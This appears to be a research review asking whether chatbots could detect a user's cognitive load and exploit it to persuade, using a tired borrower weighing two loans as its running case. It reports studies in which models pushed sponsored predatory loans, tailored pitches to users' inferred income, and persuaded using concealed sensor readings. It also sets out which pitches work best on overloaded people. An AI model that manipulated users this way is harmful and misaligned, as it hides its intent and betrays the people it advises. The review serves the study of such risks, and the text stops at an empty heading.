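# Can persuasive language models detect and exploit a user's cognitive load?

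## Cognitive load and the steps from noticing it to exploiting it

Cognitive load is the share of a person's working memory that is in use at a given moment. A loaded user is someone whose load is high enough to impair careful thought about a message, such as a parent reading an insurance offer while helping with homework. Chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn to write replies from huge collections of text, now advise people about money, health and politics, and people consult them in all sorts of conditions. A chatbot that could tell when a user was loaded might explain things better, but it might also change how it persuades the user in ways that harm them.

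Suppose a woman who needs to borrow $5,000 is comparing two loans with an assistant at half past midnight. Loan A costs $161 a month for three years, for a total of $5,796. Loan B costs $116 a month for five years, for a total of $6,960. She began by asking about fees and early repayment in full sentences. Now she types "so which" and "2nd one is less?", and asks again about a fee that the assistant explained four messages ago. The company behind the assistant earns a commission on loan B. The assistant could give her both totals, or it could truthfully reply that loan B has the lower monthly payment and that the application takes two minutes.

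The commercial half of this case is already real. OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models do when the operator's standing instructions ask them to favour sponsors. When the sponsors included predatory lenders, GPT-5.1 recommended those lenders in 71% of trials. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test on ten openly available models and counted 958 of 1,000 trials in which the model promoted payday lending to a user in financial distress. Their count came from a keyword search, which also catches replies that warn against payday loans. They put that error below 2% after reading thirty replies, which is too few for such a precise figure. Chatbot persuasion also affects what real customers choose. When Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial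 Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let people pick a free e-book, 61.2% chose a sponsored title after talking to a persuading chatbot, against 22.4% with ordinary search placement. These experiments did not address the other half of the case, her being worn out.

### Working memory and two kinds of load

Working memory holds the small amount of information that a person is using right now, such as one loan's total while she reads the other's. The psychologist George Miller suggested in 1956 that people can hold about seven items, and Nelson Cowan later put the limit nearer four chunks. A chunk is a group of items that means something as a unit. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks. The limit also depends on the material. People recall about eight digits, close to six concrete words, and only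 one or two shaded cubes. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which people who could not silently rehearse recalled about three chunks. Many psychologists now attribute the limit to attention, but according to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, they still disagree about how to define and measure it.

Two loans with four figures each are past most of these limits. Reddy (2026), in *The Keyhole Effect*, turns the problem into arithmetic:

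O = max(0, m − v − W)

Here m is the number of items a user needs to reason correctly, v is the number they can see, W is their working-memory capacity, and O is the overload. If they need eight figures, can see one and have a capacity of four, the overload is three. If they can see four figures at once, it drops to zero. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has tested the formula and it treats every item as equally demanding. The basic idea is sound enough, though, since a scrolling chat pushes earlier figures out of sight and the user has to remember them.

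Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, divides load by where it comes from. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the task itself, and grows with the number of things a person must consider in relation to one another. A monthly payment means little without the length of the loan. Intrinsic load also depends on who is doing the task, because a mortgage broker sees "14% over five years" as one familiar pattern where a first-time borrower sees several separate facts. Extraneous load comes from how the information is presented. If the assistant gives one loan's cost per month and the other's as a total, or scatters the fees across six messages, the loans are no more complicated but comparing them is harder. (Some versions of the theory add germane load, the effort of building lasting knowledge, which matters mainly for teaching.)

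The assistant can do little about the intrinsic load of a loan, but it writes half of the conversation, so it has a good deal of control over the extraneous load. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimated both kinds of load from the transcripts of 34 finance professionals working with a chatbot. They found that extraneous load was associated with lower-quality work about three times as strongly as intrinsic load was. An assistant could therefore overload a user who wasn't overloaded to begin with, either deliberately or through bad writing.

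### Load, tiredness and ability

Short, muddled messages after midnight from someone comparing loans can have several causes besides cognitive load. Fatigue builds up over hours of effort or lost sleep and makes a person less able or willing to think hard. It persists after she closes the loan page, unlike the load from comparing the loans. Distraction is attention to something else, such as a television or a crying child. It raises load if the other thing occupies working memory, but a bored user who has half stopped reading may have plenty of capacity left. Stress is a reaction to threat or pressure, and someone can be frightened about money while doing nothing mentally demanding. Low ability or unfamiliarity with finance raises the load of the same comparison whenever she attempts it.

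Cognitive load, fatigue and stress overlap in practice. A tired person has less mental capacity for the same comparison, and worry may take up part of a stressed person's working memory. Load still needs to be distinguished from ability, because load is a passing state and ability is a lasting trait. To detect load, a system has to pick up a change within one person, such as a difference between a borrower's first ten messages and her last five. If it picks out people who always write short, confused messages, it has only identified a type of customer. The remedies also differ, since a night's sleep may help a tired borrower but won't help someone who has never understood interest.

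### How a laboratory establishes load

The most direct way to study cognitive load is to impose it. An experimenter asks a random half of the participants to remember an eight-digit number while they read a message, and the other half just read. Because the groups are assigned at random, the experimenter can attribute a reliable difference between them to the extra task. The second task can also measure load, since worse performance on it indicates that the main task left people less capacity. But participants sometimes give up on remembering the digits without saying so. The digits also have nothing to do with the message, whereas the borrower's load comes from the decision she is trying to make.

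*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) comes closer to her situation because the chat itself imposed the load, through a long, complex dialogue that included arithmetic and things to remember. Participants' average rating of their effort rose from 2.00 to 2.98, and they took longer to respond. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), another chatbot study, used the same kind of load, and its checks also confirmed that participants were loaded. But load only slightly strengthened people's preference for the existing option in a budgeting task and made no difference in an investment task. Evidence that someone is loaded is therefore not enough to show that they will choose differently.

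Those effort ratings came from NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on which people rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. It measures how hard the task felt, which timing the task cannot show. Scores can also reflect things other than load, since an irritating assistant will raise the frustration score whether or not it makes people hold more in memory. Lepine and colleagues add that the questionnaire cannot track load from moment to moment within a conversation or separate the load from the user's own messages from the load from the model's replies, and that filling it in repeatedly interrupts the work.

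Physiological measures can be taken continuously without asking the user anything, but they are ambiguous. Pupils widen in dim light and with excitement as well as with mental effort. *Prism* (2026), which presents a chatbot intended to reduce load, recorded the brain's electrical activity in 20 people and treated higher total power across all frequency bands as higher load. This inference is shaky because power usually rises in some bands under load and falls in others. Brain scans have a similar problem. In *A balancing act of the brain*, activity in part of the prefrontal cortex rose steadily as a memory task grew harder, while activity in the precuneus, a region further back, jumped between the fourth and fifth levels of difficulty. A reading from one brain region or one sensor is evidence about load only once someone has checked it against tasks of known difficulty, preferably on the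 same person.

### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to judge for themselves. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) likewise treats manipulation as one part of persuasion, and rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and open goals, as another. Usage varies. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reserves "persuasion" for open appeals to conscious deliberation, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation by the target's lack of full awareness or understanding.

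Philosophers have not settled what counts as manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) reviews the main definitions. If manipulation has to bypass reason completely, hardly anything short of hypnosis qualifies. If it has to be hidden, framing tricks count but nagging and guilt trips don't, because the victim notices them. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) adds that the bypassing test is also too broad, since people accept much ordinary testimony without consciously reasoning about it. The borrower who believes the assistant's figure for a fee does the same, and she has no complaint if the figure is right.

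Exploitation of load is narrower than either. A system exploits load when it picks a message because the user is under load, and the message works because she cannot examine it properly. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists hidden intent, the use of a vulnerability and personal targeting as separate features of manipulation, not all of which need be present. An assistant that conceals its commission, relies on the borrower's confusion and chooses its pitch because of that confusion has all three. It would still be exploiting her load if it disclosed the commission.

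An assistant can simplify its answer for a tired user without exploiting her, as long as the simpler answer helps her compare the loans. Suppose it replies: "Loan A costs $1,164 less in total. Loan B costs $45 less each month. You can decide tomorrow." The reply is short because she is tired, and it leaves her better able to judge than a full page would. "Loan B saves you $45 a month" is even shorter and also true, but it omits loan B's higher total cost, the fact that counts most against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point more generally about nudges, which are subtle influences on a choice that stop short of coercion. It says that making information easier to understand can look inherently innocent, but selecting which information to show may not be.

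Some designers want systems to respond to load for the user's benefit. *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models* (2025) proposes one that would respond to signs of overload with short summaries and suggestions to take a break. Persuading busy people can also be fair. In *Driver Assistant* (2025), a language model urged people in partly automated cars to put aside their other activities, and they did fewer of these activities than with ordinary warning alerts. The persuasion was open and meant to keep them safe. A reply that says only "take loan A" is harder to classify. It spares the borrower from comparing loans, which she may appreciate, but it leaves her relying entirely on the motives of whoever runs the assistant.

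### The four links

For a system to exploit load by detecting it, four things must all hold:

1. The user's signals reveal load. Her messages or behaviour differ when she is loaded, and differ in a way that tiredness, haste or a small phone keyboard would not equally explain.
2. The system forms a load estimate, that is, a guess from those signals about how loaded she is.
3. It chooses a different strategy because of that estimate. With the same conversation and a different estimate, it would have chosen otherwise.
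4. She moves further than she would have under a fixed policy, meaning one persuasive strategy for every user.

Any one step can fail even when the others appear to hold. A model that answers short messages with short messages may only be matching the user's style, without estimating their cognitive load. The fourth step is easy to overlook because a pushy sales pitch may work better on tired people than on rested ones without any detection. If the same pitch is also the best one for rested people, a seller gains nothing by finding out who is tired. Loaded users would still be harmed, but by a pitch that everyone receives.

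*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing every step from noticing cognitive load to exploiting it. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset and each held four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which argued against their opinions. In half the conversations, the model received their heart-rate and pupil readings, with instructions to infer their state, choose a tone accordingly and not mention the signals. Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the version that used it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Across the whole study, they moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

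The difference is striking for such a small study, but it does not establish that the model noticed cognitive load and exploited it. The study did not measure load. It also switched the heartbeat readings and the instructions on and off together, so the gain may have come from the instructions. With sensing on, the model asked fewer questions and made more flat assertions. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, against 92% with sensing off. If assertions persuade people better regardless of load, a model that always favored them would have done as well. A useful next comparison would keep the instructions but give the model another person's heartbeat readings.

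### Able to, or inclined to

A model that can exploit cognitive load when instructed to may never do so without instructions. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish efficacy, how well a model's manipulation works on people, from propensity, how often the model attempts it, and found that one does not consistently predict the other. In one of their experimental conditions, the model received a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. In another, it received only the hidden goal. The loan assistant resembles the second condition, because its operator wants it to sell loan B but has probably not thought about customers who are awake at midnight.

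In a preliminary test by Wei and colleagues, four researchers judged whether GPT-4 Turbo's replies adapted to the user's emotional state. They saw adaptation in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both the user's bodily readings and an instruction to use them, but in only 7 of 252 when it had the readings alone.

Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that models treated customers differently by income without being told to. Their instructions encouraged the models to recommend a sponsored, more expensive flight, and the models inferred income from clues in the request. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users who seemed well off and 48.6% of the time to those who seemed poor, which on the whole protected people with less to spend. But when the customer had already asked for another airline, two openly available models, Llama-4 Maverick and Qwen-3 Next,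 brought up the sponsored flight more often with the poorer users if they reasoned before answering. Models do therefore sometimes adjust a sales pitch to an unstated fact about the user, and this can disadvantage poorer users. Income is easier to act on than cognitive load, though, because a mention of someone's job can reveal it and it stays the same throughout a conversation.

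## How load changes a person's response to persuasion

Cognitive load makes some messages more persuasive and others less so, depending largely on the quality of their arguments. A seller therefore can't assume that a tired person will be easier to persuade. Psychologists have studied the effects of load on persuasion since the 1960s, usually by giving people a second task while they listen to a speech or read a text.

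### How people weigh a message

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, from the 1980s, starts with how much a person elaborates on a message, which means thinking about its arguments and checking them against what she knows. Suppose the assistant tells the borrower to take loan B because its payments are lower. To examine that argument, she has to understand it, remember that loan B runs two years longer, find both totals, and decide whether paying $45 less a month is worth paying $1,164 more over the life of the loan. As she does this, she has her own thoughts for and against loan B, and her opinion depends on the balance between them. Petty and Cacioppo called this the central route to persuasion.

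The central route requires motivation and ability. The borrower has to care about the answer and have enough time, knowledge and free working memory to follow the argument. Load reduces ability but not necessarily motivation, so she may care a great deal about the loan and still lose track of the totals. She will probably form an opinion anyway, using cues she can judge without following the argument, such as whether the assistant sounds like an expert or how many reasons it gives. Petty and Cacioppo called this the peripheral route, and they treated the two routes as ends of a scale, with most people somewhere in between. Mood can also act as a cue. Distracted people are more likely to base an attitude on how they happen to feel while reading, and more time to think reduces this effect.

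Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar distinction between systematic processing, which is careful examination of the arguments, and heuristic processing, which is applying a rule of thumb such as "experts are usually right". Chaiken and her colleagues added that people think until they feel as confident as the decision requires, and prefer to reach that confidence with little effort. For a loan, the borrower may want to be fairly sure. If load prevents her from becoming sure by comparing totals, she can rely on a rule of thumb, settle for less confidence, or leave the decision until morning, which doesn't help the seller.

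Chaiken's model also allows both kinds of processing to happen at once. Trust in a source can make a good argument more persuasive, a bad enough argument can cancel out the effect of trust, and trust can affect how someone interprets an ambiguous argument. A borrower under moderate cognitive load might follow the numbers and still interpret a vague phrase like "flexible terms" favorably because they trust the lender.

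Under both models, the effect of load depends on the quality of the arguments, because load interrupts the thoughts a person would otherwise have had. Those thoughts would mostly have been objections to a weak argument or approval of a strong one, so load makes weak arguments more persuasive and strong ones less. As a made-up example, suppose a strong case moves rested listeners 3 points towards the speaker and a weak case moves them 1 point away. Listeners who can't follow the argument move 1 point towards him in either case, because of his confident manner. Load then makes the strong case 2 points less persuasive and the weak case 2 points more persuasive, so its average effect across the two is zero.

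### What distraction does to arguing back

In *On Resistance to Persuasive Communications* (1964), Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby played college men a speech attacking fraternities. Some watched the speaker deliver it, while others heard it over an unrelated comic film about a painter. Across three such experiments, fraternity members who watched the comic film on the whole moved further towards the speaker's view than members who watched the speaker. For men who didn't belong to a fraternity, it made no difference which film they watched.

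Festinger and Maccoby attributed this to counterarguing, which is silently arguing against a message you disagree with. Fraternity members had plenty of objections, but the comic film distracted them from thinking of any. Non-members had less reason to object. The film may also have put viewers in a good mood, which can persuade people by itself, though it should have cheered up non-members too.

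People intend to argue back more against messages they oppose. Miller, Hutson and colleagues (2023), in *The role of individual differences in resistance to persuasion on memory*, showed a campaign video about abortion to 153 American students with firm views on the issue. Students who saw the opposing side's video rated their intention to counterargue at 5.35 on average, compared with 4.07 for those who saw their own side's. When a listener has no objections, there is no counterarguing for distraction to disrupt. A University of British Columbia thesis, *The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change* (1976), tested distraction with a cultural truism, a belief so widely shared that people have rarely had to defend it, and found that distraction did not increase persuasion. This fits the counterarguing explanation if the participants had few defences ready,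 but the thesis recommends a stricter test on a more contested topic.

In *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (1976), Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock varied the quality of the arguments, which Festinger and Maccoby had not done. Students listened to a speech about tuition fees while noting where on a screen an X flashed. The X appeared about every fifteen seconds in the easiest version of the task and every three seconds in the hardest. One experiment used a speech for raising fees and the other a speech for cutting them, and each speech had a strong and a weak version. As the task got harder, agreement rose among students who heard weak arguments and tended to fall among those who heard strong ones. Students with harder tasks also wrote down fewer objections to the weak speech afterwards, and fewer approving thoughts about the strong one.

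According to Macmillan's *The Effects of Distraction on Persuasion*, a textbook figure based on these data, mildly distracted students agreed with the fee cut more if the arguments were strong and disagreed with it if they were weak. Argument strength made no difference to agreement among highly distracted students.

Researchers in this tradition usually test arguments on undistracted people, then label an argument strong if it produces mostly favourable thoughts and weak if it produces mostly objections. This works for experiments, but it doesn't tell anyone in advance whether a given sales pitch is strong or weak. "Loan B saves you $45 a month" may be a weak argument to someone who thinks about totals and a strong one to someone who can't make this month's rent. A seller would have to test the pitch on undistracted customers to find out whether load makes it more or less persuasive.

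Too much distraction can also prevent persuasion, because people who miss the message altogether can't be persuaded by it. David Buller's 1986 meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of many experiments, found no general advantage in distracting an audience. Distractions unrelated to the message tended to reduce people's understanding and, if anything, made them less persuaded. Distractions that drew attention to the speaker helped speakers whom the audience found credible and hurt the others. This is roughly what dual-process models predict if distracted people are relying on cues instead of arguments. A source people distrust may therefore be less persuasive when the audience is distracted.

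### Believing what is marked false

A person under load might also have trouble rejecting claims she knows to be false. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people cannot understand a statement without believing it, at least for a moment, and that rejecting it is a separate step that takes effort. He took the idea from Spinoza, whereas Descartes held that people understand a statement first and decide afterwards whether to believe it. If Gilbert is right, load should interfere with the second step and leave people believing claims they would otherwise have rejected.

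Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tested the effect of interruption using statements about the Hopi language, such as "a tica is a fox". The word "true" or "false" followed each statement, and on some trials participants had to respond to a tone as quickly as they could. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, report that participants correctly recalled 55% of the false statements without the tone but only 35% with it. The tone did not reduce correct recall of true statements, which was 55% without it and 58% with it.

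In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) asked participants to read two crime reports and sentence the criminals. Participants knew that statements in black were true and statements in red were false. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other more excusable. Half of the participants also had to search a moving string of digits for the number 5. According to *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, an online essay about the experiment, undistracted readers gave average sentences of 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 years when they excused it. Distracted readers gave 11.15 and 5.83 years, so the second task widened the gap from one year to more than five.

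Later researchers have narrowed these dramatic results a good deal. Hasson and colleagues pointed out that learning that a tica is not a fox tells you nothing about what it is, so people mostly have to remember the statement with a "false" label, which is easy to lose. Learning that someone does not own a television, however, does tell you something about them. In an experiment with 20 Princeton students, an interruption made people misremember false statements as true only if the statements were uninformative when false. In a second experiment, students were quicker to recognise words implied by a statement if they knew it was true than if they had not yet been told whether it was true, which suggests that people can hold off believing something. Both experiments had tiny samples. Still, most claims in a sales conversation are informative when false. For example, if loan B does not have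 free early repayment, then it has a fee, and the borrower can remember the fee.

Knowledge of the subject helps too. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann found in *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read* (2009) that people with firm beliefs about a subject could reject false statements about it even under load. A mortgage broker, for example, would presumably reject a wrong claim about compound interest even while distracted.

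Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, used the crime reports again. They played recordings to 74 students in Brussels, with one voice reading the true statements and another the false ones, and asked half of the students to count forms of the French verb *avoir*. False statements swayed both groups. The gap in severity between the two kinds of report was 0.48 standard deviations for students who counted verbs and 0.57 for those who didn't, a difference well within chance. Counting verbs may be an unusual distraction, because it makes people listen closely. But Pantazi and colleagues also ran a written version almost identical to Gilbert's and again found that false statements influenced people regardless of load. On this evidence, people are bad at ignoring false information, and those under load aren't especially vulnerable.

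Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, tested whether a correction can backfire by making a false claim familiar. They compared people who had seen an obscure claim only with a "FALSE" tag to people who had never seen it. They measured beliefs after a week so that memory of the tag could fade. Across three experiments with 1,718 participants, they found substantial evidence overall against a backfire. One of the experiments added load while people read. Gilbert's experiments did not compare their readers with people who never saw the false statements, so they leave open whether readers under load would have been better off without the labelled claim.

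### Choices about money

Economists have studied how load affects choices when no one is trying to persuade the person choosing. Cary Deck and Salar Jahedi, in *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Economic Decision Making* (2015), reviewed experiments that imposed load on people making choices and added two of their own. Their participants kept digits in mind while they did sums, chose between gambles, and chose between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. Under load they did worse at the sums, avoided risk more, and were more impatient for money. There was also weak evidence that load made them slightly more prone to anchoring, which means letting an arbitrary number pull an estimate towards it.

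Difficulty with arithmetic matters most for the borrower. To see that loan B costs more in total, she has to multiply $116 by 60 and $161 by 36, or at least notice that she should. Impatience also favours loan B. Risk aversion could go either way, since a nervous borrower might take the lower payment or might refuse to sign anything at midnight. These effects change what people would choose on their own, so a persuader whose product suits the change has less persuading to do. They don't show that load makes people give in to someone else.

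### Whether willpower runs out

A different theory, ego depletion, is often the basis for the belief that tired people give in. According to this theory, self-control draws on a limited supply, so using some on one task leaves less for the next. Unlike load, depletion is supposed to remain after the effort ends.

The classic experiment is in *Ego Depletion* (1998) by Roy Baumeister, Ellen Bratslavsky and colleagues. Hungry students sat in front of freshly baked chocolate biscuits and a bowl of radishes, and some were allowed only the radishes. The students then worked on a puzzle with no solution. The radish group gave up after about 8 minutes, the biscuit group after about 19. Wheeler, Briñol and Hermann applied the theory of ego depletion to persuasion in *Resistance to Persuasion as Self-Regulation* (2007). After a task meant to use up self-control, people responded more favourably to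 arguments for a policy they would normally oppose, but only when those arguments were weak.

For a while the literature looked solid. A 2010 meta-analysis by Martin Hagger and colleagues covered 198 tests and put the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations, which is respectable for psychology. But journals print positive results more readily than null ones, so an average of published studies can be far too high. Several groups of laboratories therefore agreed on methods in advance and reported whatever they found:

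| Replication | Laboratories | Participants | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger and colleagues (2016) | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| Vohs and colleagues (2021) | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 |
| Dang and colleagues (2021) | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 |

An effect of 0.04 or 0.06 on this scale is too small to matter to anyone selling loans. Defenders of the theory reasonably objected that the computer task in the 2016 replication was too mild to deplete anyone. But Kathleen Vohs had published depletion research for years, and her group chose its procedures with the help of other experts in the field and still found almost no effect. Dang's group found a small effect with another task, so a weak version of the theory may still hold.

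The replications leave little support for the idea that people become easier to persuade shortly after resisting something or concentrating hard. A system that treated a user as vulnerable because they had just completed a difficult form would be relying on a theory that has mostly failed its best tests. The replications don't show that exhaustion is harmless, though, because their participants did only a few minutes of tedious work, which is far from being awake for nineteen hours.

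### Advice from an AI system

The persuasion experiments mostly used speeches and printed texts. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the loan assistant. The analysis covered 455 people, who each made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards, debt and retirement savings. Participants chose an option, saw a message from an AI adviser, and could then change their minds. Participants were randomly assigned to an adviser that always gave advice or one that sometimes abstained and showed only "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and Wolczynski and colleagues counted how often people switched to the recommended option. Afterwards, participants rated how mentally demanding the tasks had been.

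People who reported more burden accepted the advice less often. Each extra point on the five-point burden scale was associated with a drop of 0.221 in the log-odds of acceptance, which is about a fifth off the odds. At that rate, a 60% chance of acceptance would fall to about 55%. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true drop could be anywhere from nearly zero to almost twice as large.

This is an association, because the experimenters randomised the abstaining but not the burden. Arguing with the adviser and turning it down may have made the session more taxing, in which case the refusal caused the burden. Wolczynski and colleagues say the result is consistent with their explanation but does not demonstrate it. The advice was also sound every time, so a burdened participant who ignored it may have failed to appreciate a good argument, as Petty's distracted students did. Accepting the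 advice also meant giving up an answer already on the screen, while keeping it took no effort. In one of the chatbot studies, too, load slightly strengthened people's preference for the existing option.

The adviser's abstaining affected self-declared experts differently from everyone else. Among the 30% who rated their own financial skill highest, acceptance on the last two decisions was 38.2% if the adviser had always spoken and 53.3% if it had sometimes kept quiet. These people also reported less burden with the quieter adviser. Everyone else accepted slightly less often with it (68.1% against 73.4%) and reported the same burden either way. When Wolczynski and colleagues looked only at questions that the experts had first got wrong, acceptance under constant advice fell from 56.7% early on to 41.4% later. That breakdown rests on 182 answers, so the exact figures deserve little weight.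 Still, more advice seems to have tired these people and made them less receptive, which would work against a pushy seller.

The other recent study is a bachelor's thesis with no human participants, so it needs more caution. In *Too Distracted to Think Straight?*, written at Delft University of Technology, Glinkowski (2026) asks how distraction affects young adults' ability to tell true AI-generated statements from false ones. He did not obtain ethics approval in time to recruit people, so he had GPT-5.5 play 159 invented people aged 18 to 25. He added load by putting extra chores in the prompt, such as writing a sentence in reverse word order. Accuracy was 87% with no extra chores, 84% with one and 80% with several. Confidence fell slightly under the heaviest load, and the personas' willingness to share the statements did not change.

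Glinkowski warns that these results are not direct evidence about real young adults, and his data support this warning. All 53 personas in the heaviest condition rated how loaded they felt at exactly 6 out of 7, which no group of 53 people would do. In trial runs with a small Llama model, accuracy stayed at 100% whatever the load. The thesis may reveal something about how GPT-5.5 simulates a distracted person, or about how extra instructions degrade its answers, but it adds no evidence about real people.

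### What a persuader could count on

The best-supported effect of load is that it makes people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. The distraction experiments show this directly, and the thoughts that people listed help explain it. Deck and Jahedi's finding that people under load did worse at sums is consistent with this. There is also decent evidence that distraction suppresses objections in people who already had them. Support for the idea that people under load believe whatever they read is much narrower, and comes mainly from experiments using bare statements that convey little when false. The evidence for ego depletion is too weak to support any practical use.

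Load can make people harder to persuade because they miss the message, distrust the source, fail to recognize a good argument, or stick with a choice they already made. None of the evidence here shows that load makes people easier to persuade in general. Much of it comes from students who heard a prepared speech and could not ask questions. A chatbot can repeat itself and answer objections, which might make up for some of what a user under load misses. An experiment that gave people strong or weak arguments in a live chat, with and without load, would show whether the same pattern holds in conversation.

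If it does, the borrower's cognitive load probably makes the pitch for loan B more persuasive, because she would have to calculate a total to see the flaw. An honest case for loan A becomes somewhat less persuasive for the same reason, unless the assistant calculates the total for her.

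## Estimating load from the text of a conversation

A company that wanted to know whether the borrower was under cognitive load would probably start with her messages, since the assistant already has them and no sensor or questionnaire is needed. Researchers have found some patterns in how people talk under load, and have built several ways to score chatbot transcripts for load. But the two main transcript studies, one of finance professionals and one of ordinary users, did not check their scores against participants' actual load.

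### Signs in the user's own messages

Writing a sentence takes working memory, because the writer has to keep its beginning in mind while planning its end. A borrower who is also holding several loan figures in her head may therefore write less, and more simply. That could explain a message like "So which", but rested people in ordinary conversation also leave out whatever the other side already knows. Lepine and colleagues point out that this kind of ambiguity saves effort when the context is clear, and after ten messages about two loans, the meaning of "which" is fairly clear.

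The message "2nd one is less?" is harder to interpret because it could mean less per month or less in total, and those have opposite answers. To make a reference clear, a writer has to keep track of what the reader can work out, which is easy to neglect when working memory is full or when typing on a phone.

Her repeated question about the fee looks most like forgetting, since the assistant explained it four messages ago. But she may have doubted the answer, or found it quicker to ask again than to scroll up. Rephrasing is even more ambiguous, because people also rephrase when a chatbot has misunderstood them. A request for clarification shows that she didn't understand something, but a well-rested first-time borrower might send the same message. Asking also takes effort, so someone who is tired enough may stop asking and agree to things, which would make her transcript look smoother than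 before.

A statement such as "I'm exhausted, can we just finish this" is probably the best single clue to a user's cognitive load, and any current chatbot can recognize it without a special detector. However, it is stronger evidence of tiredness than of load, and people sometimes say it to end a conversation politely. Many users under load will never say anything like it, so its absence is only weak evidence that load is low.

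Most of the evidence for linguistic markers of load comes from speech, and some of it is unexpected. Khawaja, Chen and Marcus (2012), in *Analysis of Collaborative Communication for Linguistic Cues of Cognitive Load*, studied 33 members of Australian bushfire management teams working together in incident control rooms. Under high load, they talked more and used longer sentences. They also used more words of disagreement, more plural pronouns such as "we", and fewer singular ones such as "I".

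A detector that treated short sentences as a sign of load would have misread the teams in the bushfire study, whose sentences got longer under load, probably because a harder incident gave them more to coordinate. A borrower alone with a chatbot has nobody to coordinate with. Her sentences might get shorter under load, but the study provides no evidence of this. It also compared averages across levels of load, which is easier than telling from one person's words whether she is under load at that moment.

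### Scoring a transcript turn by turn

Lepine and colleagues looked at how the conversation fitted the structure of the task and mostly ignored style. Their participants were finance professionals who had up to ten hours to value a fictional tyre manufacturer in merger talks, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. To work out what each message was about, they broke the valuation down into 101 subtasks, such as choosing a discount rate, and had 87 other finance professionals review the breakdown. The researchers then labelled every mention of a subtask in the transcripts by hand, producing more than 8,500 labels.

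The estimate of intrinsic load starts with a score for each subtask, which is the sum of its ratings on seven features, including how much evaluation it requires and how far its parts depend on one another. Experts rated some subtasks, and an AI system extended the ratings to the rest. A message gets the average score of the subtasks it mentions, so one that mentions subtasks scored 10 and 13 gets 11.5, whoever wrote it. The researchers also tracked features of the conversation that could add to this load, such as "dependency debt", which builds up when someone turns to a subtask without having recently dealt with the steps it relies on. For example, the borrower would add to this debt by asking which loan is cheaper overall before anyone had worked out the totals.

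For extraneous load, which is harder to estimate, the researchers used a knowledge graph, a network that links related concepts. Suppose a user asks how to project a company's cash flows and the model replies with advice on choosing similar companies for comparison. An ordinary measure of topic would rate the reply as relevant because both subjects belong to valuation, but they lie some distance apart in the graph, and the score includes a penalty for that distance. The score also depends on whether the reply addresses the subtasks the user raised, whether any new material connects back to them, and what the conversation has already established about each one. The less coherent the exchange is by these standards, the higher the estimated extraneous load.

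The main analysis covered 1,178 observations, each of one person's work on one subtask, but they came from only 33 people. A rise of one standard deviation in extraneous load went with work that graders scored about 0.47 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5, roughly three times the drop of about 0.15 points for intrinsic load. Of the specific habits the researchers examined, the model switching to a subtask the user had not asked about was most strongly linked to poor work.

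Users who raised several closely related subtasks in one message produced better work on average, even though cognitive load theory counts this as an extra demand on memory. This result is a problem for anyone hoping to build a detector, because a dense, complicated question can come from someone who is struggling or from someone who understands the task well.

A user's extraneous-load score also tended to resemble the score of her own previous message, and had no reliable connection to the model's reply in between. The analysis compared each person with herself, so the resemblance isn't just due to some people always writing messily. It may mean that load lasts for several messages, which would give a system time to detect it. But people also stay on the same awkward topic for several messages, which would produce the same pattern.

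Lepine and colleagues describe their scores as "theory-grounded proxies", not direct measurements of what anyone felt. They also say that the study cannot establish causes, since a difficult subtask might both confuse the user and cause the model to make mistakes. They reran the analysis with 86 combinations of settings, and the links between load and quality never changed direction. This rules out a lucky choice of settings as the explanation, but the scores could still be measuring something other than cognitive load.

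To use this method, a lender would need a breakdown of the task of choosing a loan, a new knowledge graph, and labels for every message, although a current language model could probably do much of the labelling. The professionals' messages averaged 34 words and the model's replies averaged 404, so the method is mostly scoring the assistant's writing. A high score may therefore reflect how confusing the assistant has been more than the state of the customer.

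### Demand in the text, load in the reader

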